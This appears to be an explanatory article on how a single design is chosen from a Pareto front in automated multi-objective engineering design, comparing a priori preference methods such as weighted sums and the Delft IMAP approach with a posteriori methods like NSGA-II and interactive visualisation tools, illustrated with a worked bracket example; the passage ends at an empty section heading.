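# The human decision-maker in automated multi-objective design

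## Why an optimiser returns many designs and someone has to pick one

Multi-objective design is the search for a product, building or system that does well on several measured goals at once, such as low mass, low cost and high stiffness. These goals usually conflict, because a lighter part tends to need a more expensive material or more machining. Engineers now leave much of the search to software, which usually returns a set of designs rather than a single best one. Between any two designs in the set, each is better on at least one goal. Only one design gets built, so a person or a program has to choose.

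Generative design software produces and evaluates many candidate designs from stated goals and constraints. *T-DominO* (Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research group at the software company Autodesk, describes the desired result as a variety of good options, which the people responsible for a project then select from and modify. Dynamo's guide for practitioners, *Why should I use Generative Design?*, likewise says that generative design "doesn't choose for you."

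Chahid, Aretos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation*, redesigned the chassis of a CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, which was to carry a fold-out telescope. A commercial tool gave them more than 80 designs in under two hours, at least one for each pairing of material and manufacturing method. All of them met the required minimum vibration frequency. The mechanical engineer still had to choose the geometry, and also had to consider lead time, cost and which manufacturing processes were available.

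### Dominance and the Pareto front

An objective is a measured quantity that the designer wants to minimise or maximise. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable design must meet, and a design that meets all the constraints is called feasible.

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A feasible design is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible design dominates it, so any feasible change that improves it on one objective makes it worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of all Pareto-optimal designs. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, although Francis Edgeworth had the idea earlier.

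In symbols, let *S* be the set of feasible designs and let *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ be the objectives, all to be made small (a quantity to be made large enters with a minus sign). The problem is then

minimise ( *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*) ) over all *x* in *S*.

Design *x* dominates design *y* if

*f*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) < *f*ⱼ(*y*) for at least one *j*.

A design *x*\* in *S* is Pareto-optimal if no *x* in *S* dominates it, and the front is the set of vectors ( *f*₁(*x*\*), …, *f*ₖ(*x*\*) ) for all such *x*\*. Because the front contains objective values rather than designs, different designs can share a point on it. For example, if the objectives are mass and cost, two Pareto-optimal parts with different shapes but the same mass and cost correspond to one point.

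With a single objective, any two designs can be compared by one number, so either one is better or they are equal. Mathematicians call this a total order. Dominance gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, stress that dominance is still attractive because it needs no information about preferences beyond the objectives themselves. With so little information, however, it leaves many pairs of designs unranked.

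Take a metal bracket that should be both light and cheap. The figures are illustrative.

| Design | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 900 |
| B | 2.4 | 560 |
| C | 3.0 | 400 |
| D | 4.0 | 280 |
| E | 6.0 | 200 |
| F | 3.2 | 600 |

B and C are both lighter and cheaper than F, C by 0.2 kg and $200, so nobody who wants a light, cheap bracket has a reason to choose F, however much or little they care about mass. From A to E, the mass rises and the cost falls at every step, so in each of the ten possible pairs one design is lighter and the other is cheaper. Nothing else in the table would rank A above E or C above both. Ashby (2000) makes the same point about materials in *Multi-Objective Optimization in Material Design and Selection*, where the trade-off surface (his term for the front) identifies the best available compromises but does not distinguish between them.

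Running an optimiser for longer can leave the decision-maker with more designs to choose from. *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) optimised a car tailgate derived from a Hyundai production model, with mass and maximum displacement under a twisting load as the two objectives. One of the search methods it used was NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that keeps the non-dominated designs of each generation and breeds new ones from them. NSGA-II had found an average of 3 non-dominated designs after 50 evaluations and about 157 after 2,000, and the later designs were also better. *Deep Concept Identification for Generative Design* (2024) observes that a more diverse set of alternatives puts a heavier cognitive burden on the designer who must choose from it.

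Adding objectives makes it harder to narrow down the designs, because one design is less likely to dominate another. If *k* objectives were statistically independent, the chance that one of two randomly drawn designs dominates the other would be 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is one half for two objectives and one in sixteen for five. Conflicting objectives lower the chance further. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, sees this as a reason to use Pareto optimality only as a filter. He argues that the choice from the front remains underdetermined without explicit preferences.

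One weakness of the filter is that it assumes everyone wants each objective pushed in the same direction. Wolfert points out that more of something is often good up to a threshold and bad beyond it, or good for one party and bad for another. The design that best fits what people want can then lie off the front. An engineer can often fix this by restating the objective, for example as distance from a target mass, but only after learning that a target exists.

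A dominance comparison is also no more reliable than the numbers it uses. Lee and colleagues searched with a fast statistical approximation of the structural analysis, then checked selected designs with the full analysis. In the approximation, the "knee-point" design was a compromise between the lightest design and the stiffest one. In the full analysis, it cut mass by 7.1% and displacement by 29.4% from the baseline, while the lightest design cut them by 10.3% and 32.8%. The lightest design is therefore better on both measures and dominates the knee-point design, which the paper still presents as the balanced option.

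### Every choice implies a price

Although the table of brackets contains no ranking, it does contain exchange terms. The trade-off rate between two designs is how much of one objective is given up for one unit of the other, here the dollars paid per kilogram saved. Starting from the heaviest bracket:

| Step | Mass saved (kg) | Extra cost ($) | Trade-off rate ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | 2.0 | 80 | 40 |
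| D to C | 1.0 | 120 | 120 |
| C to B | 0.6 | 160 | 267 |
| B to A | 0.4 | 340 | 850 |

Each further kilogram costs more than the last. Now suppose that a kilogram saved is worth *v* dollars to whoever will use the bracket. The sensible choice is the design with the smallest value of cost + *v* × mass, a weighted sum of the two objectives. C is at least as good as D when

400 + 3.0*v* ≤ 280 + 4.0*v*, that is, when *v* ≥ 120,

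and at least as good as B when

400 + 3.0*v* ≤ 560 + 2.4*v*, that is, when *v* ≤ 267 (rounded).

Because the rates rise with each step along the front, a value of *v* between those limits also puts C ahead of A and E. So C is a reasonable choice only if a kilogram saved is worth between $120 and $267. The same arithmetic gives a range for each of the other designs: E below $40, D from $40 to $120, B from $267 to $850, and A above $850.

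Someone who picks C because it looks moderate may never have thought about the value of a kilogram. That person has still paid $120 to go from 4 kg to 3 kg and declined to save another 0.6 kg at $267 per kilogram. These are the terms of the swaps between C and its two neighbours, so they apply even if the value of mass is not constant. The user of a selection rule, a formula that picks one design from the front without asking anyone, accepts the same terms if the formula returns C.

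Prices of this kind exist in practice, and Ashby calls them exchange constants. *Objectives in conflict*, a set of teaching slides (Ashby, 2025), gives the value of a kilogram saved as $3–6 in a family car, $5–20 in a truck, $100–500 in a civil aircraft, $500–2,000 in military hardware and $3,000–10,000 in a spacecraft. On those figures, a car or truck maker should take bracket E and a spacecraft builder bracket A. The aircraft range runs across the bands of D, C and B, so an aircraft designer who knows only the usual price for the industry still has three brackets to choose from.

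In transport, Ashby derives these numbers mostly from the fuel that a lighter vehicle saves or the extra payload it can carry. For bicycles, he uses the slope of market price against mass and gets £80 to £1,000 per kilogram, much of which reflects what buyers perceive rather than a measurable saving. The figure can also change abruptly with circumstances. For example, a car maker whose fleet is about to miss a legal fuel-consumption limit will pay far more than usual to remove a kilogram. Any plan to automate the choice has to get this information from knowledge of who will use the part and for what, because it is not in the bracket's geometry, mass or cost.

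### The choices that come before the front

Picking one of A to E is the last of several decisions. Before the software starts, people have normally decided which quantities are objectives, which are constraints, and which designs the software may consider.

The tailgate study shows how much the problem setup determines the result. Lee and colleagues worked with domain experts to select 13 design variables from about 130 in the original model and to set the range of each. Mass and displacement became objectives, while stress became a constraint, with a limit taken from the company's internal criteria. A tailgate must also seal, close easily and stay quiet, but none of those requirements became an objective. In the CubeSat study, all of the 80-odd designs came from a specification in which the engineers set the regions that had to stay solid or empty, the loads, three aluminium alloys, three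 manufacturing methods and a target mass below 1.5 kg.

Deciding which criteria are objectives and which are constraints is a way of stating a preference. Suppose the buyer of the bracket sets a budget of $500. A and B are no longer feasible, and C is the lightest bracket left. The budget has determined the choice without anyone considering whether B's lower mass is worth another $160. Ashby's slides allow this method where the budget really is fixed but otherwise call it "cheating", because cost is no longer an objective. Hard limits can also exclude designs that only just miss them. Two of the tailgate candidates that went through full analysis exceeded the permitted stress by less than 2%, and the procedure excluded them whatever their mass.

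Which designs are dominated also depends on the list of objectives. If F could arrive in a week and the other brackets in two months, adding delivery time as a third objective would put F back on the front. Gaier and colleagues describe objectives in architecture as proxies for preferences that are often hard or impossible to define mathematically, and they include looks and comfort among the considerations that are hard to optimise. A person who rejects all five brackets and asks for F may therefore have noticed something that the objectives leave out.

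These earlier choices are separate from the choice among finished designs, so an argument for automating one does not necessarily apply to the other. A system could select a design from the front by itself while people keep full control of the objectives, or it could propose objectives and leave the final choice to a person.

### When preferences enter

The front alone does not determine a design, so every method that ends with one design must get the missing information elsewhere. The usual classification sorts methods by when they get it. This classification goes back to *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Hwang and Masud, 1979), a survey with separate chapters for methods that take preference information beforehand, progressively, afterwards or not at all. *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives* (Hwang, Paidy and colleagues, 1980) sorts about two dozen methods into the same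 four classes, which are still in general use. The person or group whose preferences determine the choice is called the decision-maker.

Four positions on automated design follow the same lines:

1. The decision-maker should state preferences before the optimisation runs, so that the software can compute the one design that fits them best (an a priori method).
2. The software should compute the front first, and the decision-maker should then choose a design from it (an a posteriori method).
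3. The decision-maker should give preferences and revise them while the search runs, learning from each batch of results what is attainable (an interactive method).
4. The system should supply the preferences itself, through a selection rule or through a stand-in decision-maker, meaning a trained model or language model that answers in place of a person.

For the bracket, a decision-maker in the first position sets a price for weight, such as $200 per kilogram, and receives C. In the second, they look at all five designs before deciding. In the third, they might see C, ask for something lighter, learn that B costs $160 more, and then choose B or return to C. In the fourth, the optimiser returns one bracket without anyone stating a preference.

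The fourth position covers more than the methods that Hwang and Masud listed as using no preference information. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Ojalehto, 2018) describes those methods as suited to cases where the decision-maker is unavailable or does not want to be involved. A language model in the decision-maker's place does express preferences. It could name the $200 before the run, steer the search during it, or pick from the finished front. The 1979 scheme sorts methods only by when preferences enter, but whose preferences they are can vary separately.

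## State the preferences first, then compute one design

An a priori method is appealing because it returns one design, with no list to go through. Its firmest defenders today are a group around Rogier Wolfert at Delft University of Technology, who work closely with the Dutch marine contractor Boskalis.

Zhilyaev, Binnekamp and Wolfert (2022) point out in *Best Fit for Common Purpose* that a building project starts with people who want something, but an optimiser that computes a front involves them only at the end. By then they can only pick from what the software found. Wolfert describes this as being confined to curated options. Asking people for their preferences first gives every party a say while all feasible designs are still available.

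Zhilyaev and colleagues also expect to save computation. If each point on a front needs its own optimisation run, a full front can take hundreds or thousands of runs, while computing one design from stated preferences takes only one. The saving is smaller compared with genetic algorithms such as NSGA-II, which produce a whole front in a single run. For their example, they used eight preliminary runs to find the range of each of four objectives, then allowed the search up to 400 generations of 250 designs to find one building.

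The last advantage is that the weights, limits and targets are written down before anyone knows which design they will produce, so an auditor can rerun the calculation and see how much each person's wishes counted. This record may not make the choice any more objective.

### Weights, and a design they never select

The most common a priori method is the weighted sum, such as the earlier cost + *v* × mass. It is a form of scalarisation, which turns several objectives into one number so that a single best design can be computed. The decision-maker usually states a weight for each objective instead of a price.

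Kilograms and dollars need a common scale before anyone can add them. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, recommend normalising each objective by its range:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The five brackets on the Pareto front range from 2 to 6 kg in mass and from $200 to $900 in cost. Each of the last three columns gives the weighted totals for a different pair of mass and cost weights.

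| Design | Mass, 0 to 1 | Cost, 0 to 1 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.51 | **0.22** | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | **0.27** | 0.28 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.31 | **0.23** |
| E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The three pairs of weights select B, C and D in turn, and each implies a price per kilogram of mass. The designs span 4 kg and $700, so that price is 175 × (mass weight ÷ cost weight) dollars, which comes to $408, $175 and $75. Someone who calls mass and cost "equally important" has therefore valued a kilogram at $175, probably without knowing it. The price also depends on which designs are listed. Removing A, which equal weights would not have selected, shrinks the ranges to 3.6 kg and $360. Equal weights then imply a price of $100 per kilogram and select D instead of C.

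Now add a design X that weighs 3.4 kg and costs $355. Every lighter bracket costs more and every cheaper one weighs more, so X is Pareto-optimal. For a weighted sum to select it, X must do at least as well as both of its neighbours at some price *v* per kilogram. It matches or beats C when

355 + 3.4*v* ≤ 400 + 3.0*v*, that is, when *v* ≤ 112.50,

and it matches or beats D when

355 + 3.4*v* ≤ 280 + 4.0*v*, that is, when *v* ≥ 125.

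No price meets both conditions, so no weights select X. On a plot of cost against mass, X sits $3 above the straight line from C to D, in a dent in the front. Mathematicians call such a stretch non-convex. *Adaptive weighted-sum method for bi-objective optimization* describes missing the Pareto-optimal designs there as a known failing of weighted sums. Marler and Arora consider non-convex fronts relatively uncommon, but in a short list of separate parts, one design slightly above the line is enough to make a dent.

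A different formula, the weighted min-max method, can reach X. For each design, it multiplies the shortfall from the best value on each objective by that objective's weight, then selects the design whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With weights of 0.4 on mass and 0.6 on cost, it selects X.

A deeper difficulty with weights is that a constant weight fixes the rate at which one objective is traded for another, but few people value the first kilogram saved exactly as much as the fourth. Marler and Arora conclude that the weights would have to vary with the objectives to reproduce someone's preferences accurately. In a later paper, *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization* (2010), they found "fundamental deficiencies" in the method as a way of stating preferences in advance.

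### Limits, rankings and targets

The epsilon-constraint method optimizes one objective and turns the others into limits. "The cheapest bracket under 3.5 kg" is a preference of this kind, and it selects X. A buyer who chooses X pays $125 per kilogram to reduce the mass from D's, but declines to pay $112.50 per kilogram to reduce it further to C's. That would be inconsistent if the buyer valued every kilogram saved equally, but it makes sense if the buyer's robot arm can lift at most 3.5 kg.

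The result depends heavily on the limit. The same instruction gives C at 3.3 kg and D at 4 kg, and at 1.9 kg no bracket is feasible. A decision-maker who sets the limit without knowing the designs cannot tell which of these will happen.

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives and uses each one only to break ties left by those above it. With mass first, it selects A, although B costs $340 less and weighs only 0.4 kg more. With cost first, it selects E. Some versions make the ranking less strict by adding a tolerance. Choosing the cheapest bracket within 20% of the lightest one's mass gives B, while a tolerance of 75% gives X.

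In goal programming, the decision-maker sets a target for each objective and the software minimises the total deviation from the targets. With deviations normalised by range as before, targets of 2.5 kg and $350 give design C. Targets of 3.2 kg and $600 give design F, even though it is dominated, because F hits both targets exactly and the basic formula counts doing better than a target as a deviation. Marler and Arora therefore warn that goal programming does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal design. The problem arises when targets are modest, and people who have not seen what is attainable are likely to set modest targets.

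Physical programming, which Achille Messac introduced in 1996, requires more detail but no weights. For each objective, the decision-maker sets ranges in ordinary units, from highly desirable through tolerable to highly undesirable, and the method converts them into a curve. If a buyer rates anything up to 3.5 kg and anything up to $375 as at least desirable, X is the only bracket that qualifies on both counts. In *Physical Programming for Preference Driven Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Reynoso-Meza, Sanchis and colleagues (2014) explain that the curves allow some loss on an objective that is doing well if this lifts another out of its undesirable range. They use the ranges to direct a search towards the useful part of the front but leave the final choice to the designer, so stating preferences early can still yield several designs.

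This accuracy requires information from the decision-maker, who must already know the problem well to fill in five ranges for every objective. Marler and Arora see this requirement as both a burden and an opportunity. They rate no single method best, since the right one depends on how much information the decision-maker can provide.

### The Delft method

van Heukelum, Binnekamp and Wolfert (2023), in *Socio-technical systems integration and design*, go furthest in asking people to spell out what they want. Their methodology is Odesys (Open Design Systems), the optimisation method inside it is IMAP (Integrative Maximisation of Aggregated Preferences), and the software is the Preferendus. One of their two cases is a plan for installing 36 floating wind turbines, held in place by 108 anchors, in which an energy company and a marine contractor both have a say. The method goes through six steps.

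1. Performance functions describe what the system physically does, such as how long each vessel works and how much force an anchor resists.
2. Objective functions turn performance into quantities that people care about. Here these are project duration, installation cost, CO₂ emissions and fleet utilisation, which measures whether the vessels would be more useful on another job.
3. Preference functions turn each objective into a score from 0 to 100 for each person. In the version by Zhilyaev and colleagues, the software first computes the best and worst attainable values and scores them 100 and 0. The person then places one point in between, and the software fits a curve through all three.
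4. Every person receives a weight and divides it among the objectives. The energy company and the contractor each have half. The company's half becomes 0.30 for duration and 0.20 for emissions, and the contractor's becomes 0.35 for cost and 0.15 for fleet utilisation.
5. An aggregation program called Tetra combines the weighted scores into one group score for each design. It looks for the overall score with the smallest squared differences from the individual ones.
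6. A genetic algorithm searches the feasible designs for the highest group score.

The curves in the third step distinguish the method from a weighted sum of masses and costs. Suppose the bracket's buyer scores 2 kg at 100, 3.5 kg at 90 and 6 kg at 0, with straight lines between these points, and scores cost on a single straight line from 100 at $200 to 0 at $900. The equal-weight average of the two scores is 84 for X, 82 for C and 80 for D, so X wins. If the mass curve were also straight, the average would be an ordinary weighted sum and X could never win.

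The fifth step is contentious, even within the group's own work. Zhilyaev and colleagues reject the weighted average of preference scores as mathematically improper. Following the theorist Jonathan Barzilai, they argue that preference has no natural zero, much as clock time has none, so that adding scores is undefined. The current version described by Wolfert nevertheless computes a weighted sum, after rescaling the scores to a common mean and spread. (On the brackets, this rescaling leaves X the winner.)

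Scores in the 2023 version also depend on which designs are being compared. Van Heukelum and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that adding or removing an irrelevant design can change the order of the others, as removing A did under equal weights. Their search therefore keeps the best design from each generation and compares these with one another separately.

### The charges against the Pareto front

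van Heukelum and colleagues make five charges against established methods. Engineers optimise physical performance apart from what people want. They do arithmetic on scales that do not permit it. They convert everything into money for lack of a common measure of preference. They accept a Pareto front as a result, although it offers a crowd of supposedly equally desirable designs and leaves the designer without an answer. And they involve the people who decide too little.

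The charge that the front treats its designs as equally desirable is partly unfair. Dominance only leaves C and D unranked, and people who compute fronts generally expect someone to choose afterwards. In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) pursue the more serious objection that the most preferred design can lie off the front, so someone choosing from the front can't select it.

They constructed six problems with two measured quantities and one or two people. To give the front the best chance of containing the preferred design, they computed it for all four combinations of minimizing or maximizing each quantity, then picked the most-preferred design from the four fronts together. In three of the six problems, the design that people liked best overall was on none of the four fronts. In two of those three, one person wants an intermediate value of something, as with room temperature.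 In the third, one person always wants more of a quantity, with diminishing returns, and another always wants less, with growing dislike. Their combined preference peaks at a middle value that neither would choose alone. They also prefer the same middle value for the second quantity, so their best compromise lies inside the feasible region, far from every front. Three in six is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, and Özer and Wolfert do not present it as one.

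The result is correct, but it applies only in some cases. A theorem in the survey by Marler and Arora shows that if people always want less of every objective, as they ordinarily do, the design they like best is on the front. Filtering therefore doesn't remove the preferred bracket design. Where people want a middle value, the front has to be drawn in terms of their preferences. If each person's score on each quantity is an objective to maximise and all weights are positive, the design with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, because a design that beat it on one score and matched it on the rest would have a higher total. The Delft group can fairly reply that nobody can draw that front without asking people for their preferences first.

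Özer and Wolfert add that asking for preferences early takes no more information than a complete procedure for choosing afterwards. This is true if the later choice uses the same curves and weights, but a person looking at five brackets needs much less preference information. To choose C, they only have to decide whether a kilogram is worth between $120 and $267, so they don't need a curve from 2 kg to 6 kg.

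### Two infrastructure cases

van Heukelum and colleagues compared IMAP with single-objective optimisation and with a min-max method, which minimises the largest weighted dissatisfaction. Their first case is a railway level crossing, where the track passes from ballast onto a stiff concrete foundation. The design variables were the spacing and the number of sleepers in the transition zone, and the objectives were maintenance cost, investment and passenger comfort. IMAP chose four sleepers 0.38 m apart, at €3,974 a year for maintenance and €3,466 to build. The min-max design had five sleepers 0.35 m apart and cost €4,305 a year and €4,382 to build, with practically the same comfort.

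The wind-farm case gave these plans:

| Plan | Vessels | Duration (days) | Cost (€ million) | CO₂ (tonnes) | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 1 barge | 110.5 | 9.96 | 3,868 | 69 |
| Min-max | 1 small vessel, 2 barges | 91 | 10.45 | 7,135 | 0 |
| IMAP | 1 small vessel, 1 barge | 72.5 | 10.47 | 3,722 | 100 |

Large gaps between the group scores mean little, because Tetra stretches its scale so that the best design in a comparison scores 100 and the worst 0, however close they are. In the railway case, the group scores are 100 for IMAP and 81 for min-max, while a plain weighted average of the individual scores gives 89 and 85. IMAP also searches for the design that Tetra rates highest, so a win on Tetra's rating shows that the search worked but is no evidence that the people involved would prefer the result.

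The min-max row for the wind farm is doubtful as well. The paper's formula gives a fleet-utilisation value of 0.175 for those vessels, but its results list 0.04. It is also hard to see why adding a second barge to IMAP's fleet would lengthen the job by more than 18 days. The comparison with the lowest-cost plan is more reliable. IMAP's plan finishes 38 days sooner and costs €0.51 million more, or about €13,400 for each day saved.

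That trade-off is the substance of the decision, and neither company stated it. It resulted from four curves and four weights, and the researchers chose the weights. In the railway case, they deliberately reversed the usual emphasis on investment cost. Van Heukelum and colleagues report that stakeholders across several projects were mostly positive about designs they would not have found otherwise. According to Wolfert, Boskalis has since used the method to build a planning tool for a fleet of about 30 vessels. That is better evidence of the method's usefulness than either table of scores.

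### Pricing trade-offs that nobody has seen

The main objection to every a priori method is that people must put numbers on their opinions "before actually viewing points in the criterion space" (Marler and Arora), that is, before they see any attainable combination of objective values. Even carefully chosen weights can lead to a design that the decision-maker finds unacceptable.

The objection is strongest for comfort, appearance or the split between two companies' interests, because a person may have no figure in mind until they face a concrete choice. It is weakest when the price comes from outside the design, such as the price an airline puts on a kilogram of weight.

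The office-building example by Zhilyaev and colleagues shows how much can depend on such figures. They simulated five rounds of a design process without real stakeholders. In the first round, construction cost and rental profit had equal weight and straight preference curves, and the best building had the largest floor area allowed, 2,500 m². In the second, the imagined stakeholders moved the middle point of the cost curve from 50 to 20 and that of the profit curve from 50 to 80. The floor area fell to 1,180 m², and profit roughly halved. Few people could say with confidence whether a middling construction cost deserves a 50 or a 20.

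The Delft group's answer is to repeat the process. Zhilyaev and colleagues present each result to the stakeholders, who may change their curves, weights or objectives and run the search again. By comparing the results, the stakeholders learn what their inputs do. van Heukelum and colleagues acknowledge that they used one-off expert judgement for their two published cases, and that drawing out preferences is in practice "inherently a dynamic and iterative process". At Boskalis, the wind-farm stakeholders adjusted their preferences or objectives over several rounds to get a better result.

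This is a good answer to the objection, but it gives up part of the original position, because preferences revised after seeing results were not stated first. Each new run reduces the saving in computation. An auditor also needs to see every revision, in order, since someone may have chosen the final weights to produce a design they already liked.

Stakeholders also learn less from repeating the process than they could, because each round shows them only one design. In the fourth round of the office example, with four equally weighted objectives, the best building had two floors and a rental profit of €0.3 million. In the fifth, the weight on profit rose from 0.25 to 0.4, and the best building had ten floors and a profit of €4.2 million. A stakeholder who saw both results still wouldn't know how a building with five floors would have performed.

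## Compute the trade-offs first, then let a person choose

An a posteriori method would have shown the stakeholders in the office example the best buildings between two and ten floors before anyone had to say how much profit mattered. The engineer Richard Balling called this approach "design by shopping" in 1999. In *Graphical Support Adapted to Designers for the Selection of an Optimal Solution*, Abi Akle, Minel and Yannou (2015) summarise his argument that designers are dissatisfied when they formulate a problem, run an optimiser and receive an answer. Like shoppers, they want to see what is and isn't available before they commit.

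The approach suits people whose preferences are still unsettled. *PAVED* (Cibulski, Mitterhofer and colleagues, 2020), which drew on work with designers of electric motors, describes preferences as typically vague and changing over time, so engineers often don't want to fix them in a formula. A bracket buyer who can't put a price on a kilogram may still know at once that $340 is too much to pay for going from B to A. If the buyer changes their mind a week later, they can choose again from the same front without another run.

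Different buyers can also use the same front. Srinivas and Deb (1994) point out that one designer's choice may not suit another designer or a changed environment, so it is useful to know the alternatives. If a car maker and a spacecraft builder both want less mass and less cost, they can choose from the same brackets, and the front is neutral between them. But only a complete front is neutral in this way, and software rarely returns one.

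### How software approximates a front

Anyone can find the front among six brackets by comparing them in pairs. A real part may have dozens of dimensions that can each take any value in a range, so software can only try a sample of designs. NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced, improves its sample in rounds:

1. Create a random population of, say, 100 designs and evaluate each on every objective.
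2. Make 100 new designs by mixing the variables of good existing ones and changing a few values at random. Evaluate these too.
3. Pool all 200 and sort them into ranks. Rank 1 contains the designs that no other design in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the undominated designs among the rest form rank 2, and so on.
4. Fill the next population of 100 from rank 1 downwards. If a rank doesn't fit completely, keep the designs with the most empty space around them.
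5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the designs stop improving.

The "empty space" in step 4 is the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm divides the gap between a design's two neighbours on the front by that objective's full range. It then adds up the results across all objectives. It always keeps the designs at the two ends of the front.

Suppose the pool contains brackets A to F and the later addition X (3.4 kg, $355), and there is room for five. F goes first because B and C dominate it. The other six all have rank 1, so crowding decides which of them to drop. A and E are the ends, and the rest score as follows:

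| Design | Mass gap ÷ 4 kg | Cost gap ÷ $700 | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.87 |

NSGA-II drops X, the cheapest bracket under 3.5 kg, so the buyer whose robot arm can lift no more than that has to take C and pay $45 more. With a population of 100, the gaps between designs would be much smaller, but the algorithm would still determine where they fall without using any information about what buyers need.

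### Ways of showing a front

With two objectives, a scatter plot is enough. Each design is a dot, and the slope between neighbouring dots is the trade-off rate. With five objectives there are ten pairs, so a matrix of scatter plots shows each design as ten separate dots. A parallel-coordinates plot has one vertical axis per objective and shows each design as a single line that crosses each axis at its value for that objective.

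Cibulski and colleagues built such a plot for engineers who design motors to order. Their example was a 700-watt motor for a vehicle's cooling fan. Two magnet materials and two numbers of magnets gave four basic layouts, and the optimiser returned 359 designs, which differed in length, cost, power loss, maximum current and smoothness of turning. The engineer drags a limit along an axis, and the designs that violate it drop out of the selection at once. (Radiotherapy planners use sliders in a similar way to move through precomputed treatment plans.)

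This is the epsilon-constraint method, but the person can see the effects of changing a limit. A bracket buyer who tightens the mass limit from 3.5 to 3.3 kg would see X disappear and the lowest price rise from $355 to $400, and could then move the limit back.

The sliders have a restriction that bears on the dispute with the Delft group. The engineer can cut off only the bad end of each objective's axis, because Cibulski and colleagues assumed that nobody would want to exclude the cheapest or most efficient motors. Three of the five engineers who tried the tool in the field found this confusing at first. After an explanation, one of them could not think of a reason for moving the other end. Preferences for a middle value seem to be rare, at least for motors.

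How a front is displayed can also influence the choice. Cibulski and colleagues abandoned an early scatter-plot design partly because the two objectives on the axes looked more important than the other three. The engineers liked scatter plots for studying one trade-off at a time and parallel coordinates for making the final choice. They had no interest in an automatic highlight on the next best motor. Cibulski and colleagues think this may be because the engineers know that the simulation contains inaccuracies, which a fully automatic choice would not account for. The engineers also have to explain their choice to customers, and they expected the display of alternatives to help. Eight engineers gave the tool an average usability score of 89 out of 100, but nobody tested whether they chose better motors with it.

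### An office from 10,000 layouts

In 2017, Nagy, Lau and colleagues, in *Project Discover*, described how an Autodesk design studio planned the company's new office in Toronto for up to 300 people. The team divided the floor plan into 15 "neighbourhoods", one for each department or project team, with shared rooms between them. Three numbers set the position of each neighbourhood and its shared rooms, which made 45 variables in all. After a staff survey and talks with managers, the team settled on six objectives:

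| Objective | What the software measured |
|---|---|
| Adjacency preference | Walking distance from each employee to the colleagues and amenities they wanted nearby |
| Work style preference | Match between a neighbourhood's light and distraction levels and what its team had asked for |
| Buzz | Amount and distribution of busy areas |
| Productivity | Likely concentration at each desk, given sight lines and noise |
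| Daylight | Natural light entering over the year |
| Views to outside | Share of desks with a clear view of the glass façade |

A genetic algorithm ran for 100 generations of 100 layouts in five days on one laptop. Nobody had to weight the six objectives beforehand. The 10,000 layouts were a small sample of the possible ones, since even two settings for each variable would allow about 35 trillion combinations. Nagy and colleagues accept that the best layout may not be among them.

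The choice was left to people. The designers plotted pairs of objectives to see which ones actually conflicted, and clustered layouts with similar variables to see which types of plan did well on which objectives. The next step was to shortlist layouts from different points along the trade-offs, discuss them with stakeholders and develop one into a buildable design. Nagy and colleagues do not report which layout Autodesk chose, who made the final decision or why. They do say that some reasons for the choice, such as beauty, would have to come from outside the six objectives.

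Project Discover documents how to prepare a choice but offers no evidence that the choice was good. Its survey-based objectives also combined the wishes of many employees into single numbers. Two layouts could have the same adjacency score even though one puts a team far from everyone it works with. Nagy and colleagues list fairness among the goals that are difficult or impossible to quantify. A person could notice the isolated team, but only by looking at the floor plans as well as the scores.

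### Choosing among hundreds of shapes

When looks matter, people need to see the designs themselves. *Dream Lens* (Matejka, Glueck and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser for viewing large sets of generated shapes. The test case was a 3D-printed stand that raises a computer monitor by 80 mm. The team varied two loads and two software settings and saved the shape at each of 74 steps of every run, which produced about 16,800 stands. Successive steps hardly differed, so they kept six steps from each run and removed extreme outliers, leaving 1,242 stands.

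Most of these stands may not be Pareto-optimal in weight or strength, but someone might still prefer a non-optimal one for its appearance. The browser shows a gallery of all the shapes beside sliders and a scatter plot of their measured properties. The user can also overlay the shapes and click with a "chisel" tool to remove every stand that has material at that spot.

Another tool lets users rank the stands by example. The user drags a few stands into a "like" box and, optionally, a few into a "dislike" box. The program gives the most weight to properties on which the examples in each box agree, so users don't have to state any weights. It then ranks all the stands by their similarity to the liked ones and their distance from the disliked ones. Two people can each make a ranking, plot one against the other and look for stands that satisfy both. This plot is a rough version of the preference-based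 front that the Delft group wants, but it comes from reactions to actual shapes and needs no preference curves.

Some people who heard about thousands of candidates told Matejka and colleagues that they would rather the computer "just pick the best one for me". The researchers argue that large sets are most useful when it is unclear which design is best, because properties conflict or looks matter. The evidence from their two user studies is more limited. In one, six volunteers with no experience of generative design completed ten search tasks, none of which took longer than 95 seconds. In the other, some of the 17 professional designers enjoyed seeing every option and others felt overwhelmed. Neither study tested whether people ended up with a design they were happy with.

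### Does the graph change the choice?

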